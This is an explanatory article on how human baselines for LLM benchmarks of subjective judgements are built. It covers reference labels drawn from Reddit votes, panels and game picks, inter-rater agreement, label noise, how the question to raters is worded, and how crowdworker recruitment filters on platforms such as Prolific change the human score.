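# Human baselines for LLM benchmarks on subjective judgements: how they are built and how the choice of crowdworkers distorts them

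## What a human baseline measures when no answer is correct

A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. Researchers report it for comparison with a language model's score. The comparison is easy to interpret on an arithmetic test because anyone can check the answers. But many benchmarks ask for subjective judgements, such as which joke is funnier, whether a remark is offensive, or which of two stories is better written. Competent people can disagree on such questions without anyone being wrong. Scoring still requires an answer that counts as right for each item, and somebody has to supply it.

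### From two jokes to two scores

Weller and Seppi (2020), in *The rJokes Dataset*, gathered 573,335 jokes from r/Jokes, a forum on the website Reddit, along with the upvotes that members gave each one. In one joke, somebody dreams of being a muffler and wakes up exhausted. It got 276 upvotes. In another, somebody has a ticket to the Fibonacci conference and hears that this year's will be as big as the last two put together. It got 20,930. (In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it.)

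The two jokes, shown together with the question of which is funnier, make up one benchmark item. The upvotes determine the reference label, the answer that counts as right, which here is Fibonacci. The forum members who voted are the reference population, the people whose judgements produced the labels. To get a human baseline, researchers recruit other people, the baseline raters, and show them the same pair. If six out of ten raters choose Fibonacci, six answers count as right and four as wrong. After a few hundred pairs, each rater has matched some share of the labels, and the average of those shares is the mean individual accuracy, say 62%. (Researchers can instead score only the raters' most common answer to each pair, which gives the majority-vote accuracy.) If the model matches 70% of the labels on the same pairs, the results table will show it eight points above humans.

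In this invented case, the model matched the taste of r/Jokes voters more often than the raters did, but this does not show that it is a better judge of jokes. The four raters who preferred the muffler joke were not wrong, since it is a good joke by the forum's own standard. Its 276 upvotes put it in the top tenth of the collection, where nine out of ten posts have about a hundred or fewer. Weller and Seppi present the scores as representative only of a very large group of Reddit users, not of humanity.

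Baseline raters are mostly crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. For years, researchers commonly found them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for work such as data checks, surveys and content moderation. Weller and Seppi's *Humor Detection* (2019) used it to see how a more general audience would rate jokes from Reddit. Mechanical Turk closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reports that many of its workers had already left for competitors. One of those competitors is Prolific, which researchers use to recruit paid participants for online studies.

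Most crowdworkers are presumably not regulars on r/Jokes. If the baseline raters differ from the reference population in a way that affects their answers, there is a pool mismatch, and the human score can drop even though nobody has judged badly. The score also depends on whether the question asks for the raters' own taste ("Do you find this funny?") or for a prediction ("Which one did readers prefer?"). A rater who laughed only at the muffler joke can still answer the prediction question correctly. A score of 62% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were and what they were asked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences between their test and the model's.

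### Accuracy as agreement

"Accuracy" on items like these is agreement with whoever supplied the labels, so it changes when someone else supplies them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people and models tagged quotations with labels from a list of twenty. The models' tags were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a label or adds an extra one. The model Llama averaged 0.44 when crowdworkers' tags were treated as the truth, and the same Llama tags averaged 0.62 when those of another model, GPT-4, were used instead.

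People can also score below 100% without making a mistake. Suppose that 60% of a population prefer the Fibonacci joke and 40% the muffler joke, and that the label is the choice of one person drawn at random. Even someone who knows this population perfectly can match the label with a probability of at most 0.6, by answering "Fibonacci" every time. A second person drawn at random, who reports their own preference, will match it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

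In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) scored five models against labels of this kind. The models played rounds of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card they can find. The label for each round was the card that one online player had picked out of ten. The models matched it in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing and 19% for a rule based on each card's popularity. Fettach and colleagues call the task largely unsolved. The popularity rule's score shows that the models had room to improve, but the data did not let the researchers measure how often two players agree on the same ten cards, so a second human might have scored 20% or 50%.

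The missing quantity is inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters give the same answers, and it can be low for humour. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people voted for the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs and were unanimous on 31.7% of them. Random voting would be expected to produce unanimity on 25%. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of readers' emotional responses over the course of a text, accounts for this by comparing each reader with the other readers, so that a model's score can be compared with the level of agreement among people.

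### Human-level and human-like

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level from human-like performance. A model is human-level at a task if its score equals or exceeds people's. It is human-like if its answers have the same pattern as people's, with similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread across the population. This definition covers only behaviour, and the processing behind the answers may be quite different.

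A model can match human accuracy without matching the split in people's answers. Suppose that on each of 100 joke pairs, 60% of people prefer the joke that the label favours, so people's mean individual accuracy is 60%. A model that always picks the favoured joke scores 100%, far above human level, but never makes the choice that 40% of people make. A second model, asked many times, picks the favoured joke 60% of the time on every pair, so it scores 60% and reproduces the human split. A third model always picks the favoured joke on 60 of the pairs and always picks the other joke on the remaining 40. It also scores 60%, so accuracy doesn't distinguish it from the second model, even though 48% of its answers would have to change to match the human split.

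Ying and colleagues recommend detecting such a gap with statistics that compare whole distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance. Both are zero when two distributions are identical and grow as the distributions become more different. Both require many human answers to each item. One suitable source is Jester, a joke recommendation website. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models simulate human answers, uses 136 questions from Jester, with an average of 779 responses each. The answer options divide a scale from −10 to 10 into five bands.

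Accuracy against a fixed label is a sensible measure of whether a model can predict which captions a magazine's readers will like, because the readers' preferences are a fact about the world. Ying and colleagues call such scoring "fundamentally misguided" for judgements of humour or morality, which goes too far for purposes like this one. Their objection holds when researchers take the score as evidence that a model judges as people do.

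### Nine benchmarks with new human answers

Ying and colleagues also tested how far people agree with existing benchmark labels. They drew 30 items at random from each of nine tasks that have a single official answer per item. Seven of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tests for language models. The other two, BigToM and the ambiguous story task from ToMBench, are about working out what other people believe, want or will do. They recruited 117 people through Prolific, at 15 dollars an hour, and collected 2,685 trials.

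Participants answered by dragging a slider between 0 and 100, for instance from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Yes-or-no items had one slider, and items with several options had one for each option. After each answer, participants reported their confidence on another slider. This second slider distinguishes a participant who is certain that a remark is only mildly supportive from one who suspects that it is very supportive.

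Ying and colleagues scored each slider answer as right or wrong. On items with two options, an answer was right if it fell on the same side of 50 as the label. Where each option had its own slider, the option with the highest rating counted as the participant's answer. The social support task had one slider and three possible labels, so 1 to 33 counted as unsupportive, 34 to 66 as neutral and 67 to 100 as supportive.

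| Task | Options per item | Agreement with official labels | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88% | 300 |
| BigToM | 2 | 82% | 285 |
| Dark humour detection | 2 | 73% | 660 |
| Irony identification | 2 | 73% | 270 |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 73% | 210 |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 72% | 330 |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 3 | 68% | 180 |
| Ambiguous story task | 4 | 53% | 120 |
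| Social support | 3 | 45% | 330 |

The average over the nine tasks is 69.7%. Ying and colleagues describe the 45% on social support as below chance, which assumes a chance level of 50%. Their own rule (one divided by the number of options) gives 33% for a task with three options, so people probably did somewhat better than guessing. Some of the figures also rest on few answers, since 120 trials on 30 ambiguous stories gave each story about four readers.

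One item from the social support task is the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Its official label is "unsupportive". Participants gave it an average rating of 69.4, just inside the supportive third of the scale, with a standard deviation of 21.6 and most ratings between 50 and 100. Only ratings of 33 or less counted as correct, about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean. The task comes from a dataset on support in online communities, and the sentence reads like one turn in a longer argument. Perhaps the original annotators took it as a rebuff to the previous speaker. Somebody who sees only this sentence cannot tell who "her" is or whom the writer is answering.

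Converting slider ratings into right and wrong answers also discards much of their information. On a two-option item, ratings of 51 and 98 count as the same answer, while 49 and 51 count as opposite answers. In one Social IQA item, participants rate possible reasons why Jan, fearing a robber, searches the house at night. The official answer is that Jan was afraid of criminals, but most participants rated all three options highly likely, including "be safe" and "secure", so a few points on a slider could decide whether an answer counted as right.

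The study is fairly strong evidence about the labels. In this sample, a model that reproduced every official label would have contradicted about three in ten of the human answers, so a perfect score would be poor evidence that it answers as people do. The study establishes less about the raters. A score of 45% does not show how many of the other 55% of answers were mistakes. The confidence ratings help somewhat. On some irony and fantasy items, participants clustered at both ends of the scale and were confident in their answers, which looks more like two readings of a text than guesswork. But people can confidently misread a sentence, and the 117 participants were a single sample, all recruited from Prolific.

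### Taste, ambiguity and error

A rater who picks the muffler joke over the Fibonacci joke may just like puns, which is a matter of taste. Another may have taken "funnier" to mean "more likely to get a laugh at dinner", because the question is ambiguous, and a third may have clicked on the wrong joke. All three lose the same point. A rater who has never heard of the Fibonacci sequence is harder to classify.

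*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys why people disagree about whether online comments are toxic, and distinguishes reducible from irreducible disagreement. Reducible disagreement shrinks when raters get more time, the missing context or the relevant knowledge, while irreducible disagreement remains because people hold different opinions. To find out which kind applies to the puzzled rater, one could explain the sequence and ask again. A switch to Fibonacci would mean that the disagreement was reducible, and a rater who still preferred the muffler would be expressing a taste. Careless clicks are also reducible, and researchers try to catch them with attention checks, which are items or measurements that detect raters who do not read or do not try. A single score does not separate taste, missing knowledge and carelessness, and the boundaries are not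 always sharp. Zhang and colleagues note that the same person may rate a borderline comment differently on two occasions.

Some items that look subjective do have a better answer. Ying and colleagues list a riddle about jelly and jam among the items whose labels clash with human intuition. Its punchline is that you can't jelly a clown into the tiny car, and its official label is "joke". That label looks right, because the task was to detect whether a text is meant to be humorous, and a riddle that plays on two senses of "jam" surely is. Participants who rated it as no joke may have missed the pun, or they may have judged whether it amused them instead.

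*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured error by having people review their own answers. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could give more than one label, and they wrote a reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons again, without names, and marked which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reasons. By that test, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained an error. In one, the first sentence gave the price of newspaper preprints as perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second put it at up to 5 dollars. The annotators had used all three labels, but only "neither" passed the review.

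Real variation remained after the review, however, with about 1.5 different labels per item, down from 1.8. The error rate is probably high for a benchmark because the items came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Whether one sentence follows from another is also less personal than whether a joke is funny.

In *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, readers write captions for a cartoon and a crowd rates them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired captions from the top ten with captions ranked 1,000th to 1,009th. If humour were purely private taste, an expert choosing the funnier caption would match the crowd's ranking about half the time. The paper gives the experts' accuracy as 90%, but elsewhere describes a model's 82.4% as matching expert performance, so the exact figure is uncertain. Either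 number is far above 50%, so there would be reason to question a rater who kept preferring the lower-ranked caption. But these pairs were chosen to have very different rankings. The muffler and Fibonacci jokes both rank in the top tenth of their forum, so personal taste probably matters more in choosing between them.

Benchmark designers can avoid the difficulty by keeping only items on which people agree, but that choice can change which model looks best. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested two families of models that handle both images and text, using social media posts that came with each annotator's labels. Larger models tended to do best on posts where annotators agreed, but medium-sized models often did better on posts where annotators disagreed.

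## Choosing the reference labels and the question for raters

Before recruiting raters, a benchmark's designers have to decide whose answers count as right. They usually take the labels from the person who wrote the text, a recruited panel, community votes, or a choice that one person made for their own reasons. They also have to word the question, and a wording that suits one kind of label can be wrong for another.

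### Four sources of reference labels

Some Reddit users end a sarcastic comment with "/s" so that nobody takes it literally. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) uses these tags as labels for one of its 23 tasks. A model reads three posts, each with a reply, and decides which of the replies are sarcastic. The label records what the writer meant, so the task measures how well a reader recovers that intention, and a reader can be wrong. But a writer who thinks the sarcasm is obvious may leave out the tag, and the reply then counts as sincere. A model gets credit only if all three answers are right. GPT-4o had the highest score in these tests, 38.5%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If its errors were independent, that would be about 73% per reply (0.73³ ≈ 0.39).

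A panel of raters can supply the reference labels when no author's intention determines them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired texts in genres such as poetry, scripts and humour. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, describes how they were labelled. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours on a shared scoring guide, then scored each text from 0 to 3 on creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

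Labels like these measure whether a model applies the panel's standard. The eight hours of calibration make the evaluators more alike, as intended, but probably also less like ordinary readers. The agreement rule is also a weak filter. When three people each choose one of two texts, at least two always agree, so the rule removes a pair only if someone scored the texts as equal.

Votes come from far more people, none of whom needs training. Kazemi and colleagues' humour task, like Zhou and colleagues' caption pairs, uses crowd ratings from *The New Yorker*'s contest, but the model has to pick out one top-ten caption placed among nine low-ranked ones. A good score means that the model can identify what a crowd liked, which may poorly predict what any one member liked. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who had voted in an arena, a website where visitors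 compare answers from two unnamed models. The researchers ranked the models separately from each person's votes. On average, these personal rankings had a correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). Another rating method gave 0.43, so the near-zero figure may be largely due to the difficulty of ranking models from one person's votes.

The last source is a single recorded choice, such as the card somebody played in a game. It is cheap, and the person chose for their own amusement rather than for pay. But a benchmark with such labels measures agreement with one person per item, and that person may have unusual taste or may have clicked in a hurry.

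### How LitBench turns votes into labels

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, members post a premise, others reply with short stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. In *LitBench* (2026), Fein, Russo and colleagues turned those upvotes into a benchmark of 2,480 test pairs. Each pair has two human-written stories based on the same premise, and the reference label is the story with more upvotes.

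For the test set, Fein and colleagues kept only stories from 2023 or later, because the models were more likely to have seen older ones in training. (They put older stories in a separate training set of 43,827 pairs.) They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, since very small counts are mostly noise, and stories shorter than 50 words or longer than 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

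They then paired the remaining stories, requiring the winner to lead by at least 25% of its own upvotes to remove near ties. A story with 10 upvotes can therefore lose to one with 14 but not to one with 13, because a lead of 3 is only 23% of 13. Luck can still decide the closest pairs. If 24 voters each tossed a coin to choose between two stories, they would split 14 to 10 or wider 54% of the time. Reddit users vote on each story separately, so the comparison is rough, but a lead of four votes is weak evidence of a preference.

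The winner also had to be the newer of the two stories. An older story has had more time to collect votes, so its lead may only reflect its age, while age cannot explain a newer story's lead. However, the rule also discards pairs in which the older story won on merit.

The last problem was that the longer story won in 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so a judge could have scored 65% by always choosing it. Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 bins by difference in length and removed pairs until the shorter story won as often as the longer one. Always choosing the longer story now scores about 50%. But if readers like longer stories because more happens in them, this step also removes part of a real preference.

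To test the filters, Fein and colleagues trained small models on less carefully chosen pairs. Accuracy on the test set levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting times and at 70% without the length balancing. The model trained without length balancing also strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Both models had many more training pairs than the filtered set contains. The experiment shows that the filters change what a model learns, but it is weaker evidence that the filtered labels are closer to literary quality, because the test pairs had passed through the same filters.

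Several biases remain. Reddit tends to show highly rated replies near the top of a page, so a few early upvotes can bring a story more readers and then more upvotes. The rule about posting times doesn't remove this effect, and may even favour stories that appeared just as a prompt was becoming popular, when more people were there to read them. Fein and colleagues name social dynamics, humour, the time of posting and the author's reputation as influences on the votes. In the first version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) also cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and accept that the benchmark reflects these groups' preferences.

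The forum's users also have their own tastes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. One prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. The winning story's twist is a joke, in which a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the shampoo and washes her hair. In the losing story, which has a twist but no joke, Satan finally defeats God, and the scene turns out to be a room in an asylum.

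Later users of a benchmark can misstate where its labels came from. *UniCreative* (2026) describes LitBench's preferences as "expert-annotated", although they are forum votes. Anyone who relied on that description would take a low score as disagreement with literary experts.

### Model scores on LitBench

The scores that Fein and colleagues published in 2025 are for models that are now old. The newer figures come from *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested reward models, trained to predict which texts people will prefer. Random guessing scores 50%.

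| Model | Agreement with LitBench's labels | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Best models trained on LitBench's own training pairs | 78% | Fein and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% | Fein and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | Fein and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% | Fein and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | Fein and colleagues |
| UltraRM-13B | 69.8% | Li and colleagues |
| EnGRICH (built on Gemma 3 12B) | 69.6% | Li and colleagues |
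| CE-RM-4B | 57.4% | Li and colleagues |

Li and colleagues tested only small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the 2026 scores are little guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would score and don't show that progress has stopped. None of the figures has a matching human score, because Fein and colleagues' crowdworkers judged a separate set of machine-written stories.

The trained models' five-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably reflects knowledge of the forum more than better literary judgement. Fein and colleagues tested their best trained model on five other collections of writing preferences. It scored 47% to 54% on four, close to guessing, and 67% on the fifth. These collections consist largely of machine-written text and edits to it, so both the texts and the labels changed, and the result cannot show which change mattered more.

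The same caution applies to *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), in which Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with expert annotators on 62.0% of story pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 60.0%. Both are well below the 73% that an older Claude model reached on LitBench. Experts' preferences may be harder to predict than forum votes, but the pairs may instead have been closer in quality.

### One player's pick out of ten

LitBench's labels combine many votes, and its filters remove the closest contests. Each label in *Cards Against LLMs* is a single online player's pick from ten cards, with no filter for close contests. Fettach and colleagues started with 148,497 rounds played between November 2023 and April 2025. They discarded skipped rounds and those that took less than 10 seconds (a sign of inattention) or more than 120 (a sign of distraction), then drew 4,947 at random from the remaining 107,562.

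The five models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each played every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time. Scores ranged from 13% to 18%, and Claude's was the highest. A player's choice counted equally as a label whether the player had hesitated between two cards or found one much funnier than the rest.

Fettach and colleagues' popularity rule, which outscored all five, chose whichever of the ten cards players had picked most often in 84,110 other rounds. It scored 19.11% even though it ignored the sentence that the card had to complete. A more elaborate statistical model, which also used the wording of the sentence and the cards, reached only 19.77%.

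The rule that beat the language models had no access to the joke, but it was derived from the players' own habits. The models were told only to "Choose the single funniest white card", which calls for their own taste, so their loss doesn't show that they have a poor sense of humour. Their choices were far from random. Each model repeated its pick in 50% to 63% of rounds when the cards were reordered, and any two models agreed in 21% to 45%. Four of the five chose jokes about the body in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for the players. Some of the agreement between models came from shared preferences like this, and some from a tendency to prefer cards in certain positions (Grok, for example, favoured the last card).

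The models differed from the players, but each round had only one player, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models differed from players more than players differ from each other. Fettach and colleagues found no evidence that the low average hid large differences between demographic groups.

### How noisy labels limit the score

An invented example shows why 18% is hard to interpret. Suppose that in every round, 28% of players would pick one favourite card and 8% would pick each of the other nine. As in the earlier example with two jokes, the label is the choice of one person drawn at random, so even a perfect predictor would always name the favourite and score only 28% on average. A second player who follows their own taste matches the first with probability 0.28² + 9 × 0.08², or 13.6%. A model that scores 18% would then agree with players more often than they agree with each other.

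If 73% of players would pick the favourite and 3% would pick each of the others, the highest possible score rises to 73%, and a second player would score 54%. A score of 18% would be poor in this case.

| | Highest possible score | Score of a second player | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players' tastes differ widely | 28% | 13.6% | 18% |
| Players' tastes are similar | 73% | 54% | 18% |

The published scores don't show which case is closer to the truth. The statistical model's 19.77% shows only that the highest possible score is at least about 20%. Researchers could estimate the middle column by showing the same ten cards to two players and counting how often they agree. Estimating the highest possible score takes many more players per round, because that score depends on how popular the favourite card is.

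Labels that combine many votes also limit how high a judge can score. In LitBench, lucky early votes may give some pairs the wrong winner, meaning that most of the forum's readers would have preferred the other story had they read both. Suppose this happens to 15% of pairs, independently of how a judge answers. A judge who always knows what readers prefer will score 85%. One who is right about readers 80% of the time will score 71%, matching 68% of the labels (0.8 × 0.85) by being right and another 3% (0.2 × 0.15) because both the judge and the label are wrong. The noise reduces the gap between the two judges from 20 points to 14.

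If a share *e* of the labels on two-option items is wrong in this way, the difference in measured accuracy between any two judges is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If 15% of the labels were wrong, the best trained models, which scored 78% on LitBench, would have been right about readers' preferences on 90% of pairs. Nobody has measured the actual error rate, so this only illustrates how much it could matter.

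Some studies do collect several human answers per item. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three people and several models rated retold stories. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of the three people's ratings. For comparison, the average correlation between one person's ratings and the median of the other two was 0.40. The model had a slight advantage because the median of three people is usually steadier than the median of two, but its score is clearly in the human range.

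A model can score well above the rate at which two humans agree, so calling that rate a ceiling can mislead. In the example with widely differing tastes, two players agree in 13.6% of rounds, while a perfect predictor scores 28%. A real case appears in *Spoiler Alert* (2026), where pairs of people judged 600 items about stories and agreed on 70.5% of them. Corrected for chance, that is a kappa of 0.395, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper treats this figure as the ceiling for a model judge, but on long stories the model exceeded the human figure.

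The choice of items also affects the comparison. Across all 600 items in *Spoiler Alert*, the model's average kappa with individual people was 0.257, below the human figure of 0.395. On the 423 items where both people had agreed, the model's kappa rose to 0.362, and *Spoiler Alert* calls the model essentially indistinguishable from another human. But the human figure still covered all 600 items, including those on which people disagreed. Another human would probably also have done better on the 423 easier items, so the fairer comparison is 0.257 with 0.395.

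### Asking for taste or for a prediction

A human score also depends on which question the raters think they are answering. With LitBench's stories, researchers could ask "Which story do you like more?" or "Which story got more upvotes?" Suppose that 70% of the forum's readers prefer the story with more upvotes in every pair. Raters who share the forum's tastes will score 70% on average on the first question, but 90% on the second if they can predict the majority's choice nine times out of ten. A model that was told to predict upvotes and scored 80% would be ten points above the human score on the first question and ten points below the human score on the second.

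Only the second comparison is fair to the raters, because they had the same task as the model. In the first, the model would get credit for guessing what the forum liked, while the raters would lose points for reporting that they liked something else.

This mismatch could easily happen with LitBench. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and, for each family of models, chose the one that gave the highest accuracy on 500 pairs from the training set. Three of the prompts ask which story is better, with or without criteria such as imagery and emotional impact, and the other three ask which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. Choosing a prompt for each family gives every family a fair chance to do well, but two models in the same results table may have answered different questions. Anyone adding a human baseline would need to know which prompt a model received before writing the question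 for the raters.

There is a good case for asking raters which text they themselves prefer. They know what they like and can answer without having visited r/WritingPrompts. Their answers also show how tastes vary between people, which researchers need to know to judge whether a model's preferences are human-like. Even a low score is informative, because it suggests that the forum's taste is not widely shared.

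Prediction questions suit labels made from votes because there is a correct answer about which story got more upvotes. "Accuracy" therefore has its ordinary meaning, and researchers can pay a bonus for correct answers, which would make no sense for questions of taste. Someone who dislikes twist endings can still recognise that other readers love them. However, the score then depends on knowledge of the audience. Raters who have never seen the forum may fall back on their own taste or on a stereotype of Reddit users, while a language model has presumably been trained on more Reddit posts than any of them has read. That advantage is part of what the benchmark should measure if the aim is to find out whether a model can forecast what an audience will like, but it distorts a comparison of literary judgement.

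Many questions don't specify whether raters should give their own opinion or predict other people's. Kazemi and colleagues ask models which caption "is the funniest", which a rater could take to mean funniest to them, to the crowd, or by some general standard. Their film task is clearer because they ask which set of films a large group of people would be likely to enjoy. The labels for both tasks come from many people's ratings, so the caption question could have been worded just as clearly.

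Other kinds of label need different questions. For the sarcasm task, raters should say whether the writer meant the reply sarcastically, not whether it amused them. For a panel's labels, raters need the panel's criteria. *Beyond Correctness* told its model judges to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance, but one instruction is a poor substitute for the eight hours that the evaluators spent on calibration. Crowdworkers given only that instruction would be at the same disadvantage. When the label is one stranger's pick, asking raters which card they prefer measures how often two people agree. Asking them to predict the pick mostly rewards choosing the popular card, because they know nothing about the player.

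When the labels come from votes, researchers can ask raters both which item in each pair they prefer and which one they think got more votes. Asking for their own preference first is probably best, since a rater who has just guessed the crowd's favourite may be drawn towards it. Researchers then have two human scores and can compare each with the score of a model that answered the same question.

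## Recruiting raters and recording who they are

Once researchers have settled the labels and the question, they have to decide which population the score should represent, which platform to recruit raters on, whom to screen out, whether to set quotas, what to pay, and how many raters and items they need. Each choice changes who takes part, which can change the human score on subjective items.

### Whom the score should speak for

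If the raters who judge joke pairs are members of r/Jokes, the human score measures how much members agree with one another. With a cross-section of American adults, it measures how much other people share the forum's taste. Both are worth knowing, but researchers have to choose which to measure before they recruit.

For *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) chose people with job experience. Their benchmark has 1,200 scenarios in which a company rule conflicts with a business goal. In one, a large customer will cancel its subscription unless the company builds a new feature, but company policy forbids custom features. The respondent can comply with the rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision to a superior. The 200 basic scenarios come from hiring, customer support, advertising and finance. Each has five variants that add a reason to break the rule, such as a bonus for keeping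 the customer.

None of the three options counts as correct, so GAIN has no reference labels. Its human baseline is the distribution of people's choices, which Kawarada and colleagues compare with the distribution of each model's choices. They recruited crowdworkers aged 23 or over with work experience, and excluded students and full-time homemakers. Seven different workers judged each scenario, which gave 8,400 decisions. The workers read the same instructions as the models, beginning with the statement that they are an employee at a company. The only difference was that people answered by pressing a button, while the models had to write out a decision and their reasons.

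The filters suit the task because people who have worked under a manager have some idea of what happens to employees who break a rule for a good reason, while many students would have to imagine it. But the filters also exclude some people with relevant experience, such as a 22-year-old who has worked in a shop for four years or a homemaker who used to run a customer support team, yet they admit a 23-year-old in a first job. Excluding homemakers probably also lowers the share of women among the raters, since the scenarios are in Japanese and most full-time homemakers in Japan are women. Because any work experience counts, a warehouse worker may have judged the scenarios about finance.

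This affects what GAIN shows about models. People broke the rule in 10.9% of the basic scenarios and 20.1% of those that offered them a personal benefit. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss did so in only 0.6% to 4.0% of the scenarios with a personal benefit. In finance, GPT-4.1's choices closely resembled people's in the basic scenarios (0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical distributions), but the similarity fell to 0.68 when a superior encouraged the employee to break the rule. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that models are more rigid than humans about financial rules, but bank staff might be as rigid as the models, since they know the legal consequences. Kawarada and colleagues accept that specialists facing real consequences might answer differently.

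The workers also disagreed a great deal about the decisions, with a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, of only 0.11. Three other crowdworkers had rated the same scenarios for plausibility, clarity and difficulty, with alphas of 0.64 to 0.78. People agreed fairly well that the scenarios were realistic and hard, but not on what to do about them. Kawarada and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign of genuine dilemmas, and they had used dummy scenarios to remove inattentive workers. But a mixture of occupations could also lower agreement, because a shop assistant and an accountant have learned different habits about rules. Researchers would need to record each worker's occupation to separate the two explanations.

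### No platform has a fixed age profile

Platforms such as Prolific store participants' answers to questions about their age, country, first language and work, and researchers can use these answers to limit who is invited to a study. Of the people invited, only those who happen to see the task and want to do it take part, so two studies on the same platform can have very different raters.

For *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues recruited 85 people on Prolific in December 2023 to judge whether a tool used in kidney transplantation was fair. In their sample, 65% were between 18 and 40 and only 6% were over 60, compared with 39% and 22% in US census figures. They attribute this partly to Prolific's tendency to attract younger participants.

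*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) used the same platform in October 2025 and got a much older sample. In two tasks, people judged whether videos were authentic or manipulated. Workers aged 36 or older made up 66% of the sample in the first task and 73% in the second. The two studies used different age bands, but people between 36 and 40 are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

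The profile even varied within a single day. Soprano and colleagues ran both tasks on 20 October, but workers over 50 made up 22.5% of the first and 35% of the second. The first task filled up in less than an hour, between 4:44 and 5:37 in the morning on the US East Coast, and nearly all of the workers lived in the United States. The second ran from 7:19 to 17:03. Time of day may not explain the whole gap, because the second task also had longer videos and, with 120 people in each task, some of the difference could be chance. Still, a task that fills within an hour can only recruit people who are online at that time. Releasing places in batches over several days would reduce this problem.

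A platform's reputation is therefore a poor substitute for recording the raters' ages, which can affect their answers.

### What each filter removes

Researchers commonly restrict a task by country, language, approval rate or education. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) describes the filters behind the human score on ReCoRD, a reading test. The 2,257 workers hired on Mechanical Turk had to live in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, and they needed at least 50 completed tasks and an acceptance rate of 95%.

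A country filter removes people who may not get a joke about local politics, but it also removes part of an international forum's audience. It doesn't guarantee that the remaining raters are native speakers either. In Soprano and colleagues' first task, every worker lived in the United States, but English was the first language of only 89%. A separate filter for native speakers helps with puns but excludes people who read English fluently as a second language, and there are presumably many of them on r/Jokes.

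An approval-rate filter removes people whose work researchers and companies have often rejected. That should mean fewer careless raters, but it also keeps out newcomers and favours people who do many online tasks. The filter may also exclude people with unusual tastes, whose approval rates will fall if some researchers reject subjective answers for differing from the majority's.

An education filter probably favours raters who are used to reading long texts. Where degrees have become more common over time, it also makes the pool younger.

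Combining a few recruitment filters can exclude most of a platform's participants. If 60% live in the right country, 85% of those are native speakers, 70% of those have a high enough approval rate, and half of those have a degree, only 18% remain. This group may differ from the other participants in ways the researchers did not intend.

The stored answers can also be out of date. Prolific's employment data had expired for 50% of the workers in Soprano and colleagues' first task and 40% in the second. A researcher who wanted to use GAIN's filters on Prolific would have to exclude these people or ask them again. Asking again is better, and a neutral question ("What is your current work situation?") helps because it doesn't reveal which answer will get somebody into a paid study.

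Some researchers also set a qualification test. For the human score on RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, workers first labelled 20 practice examples, and only those who got at least 65% right could continue. This makes sense when the examples have correct answers, but with subjective labels it selects people who share the reference population's taste.

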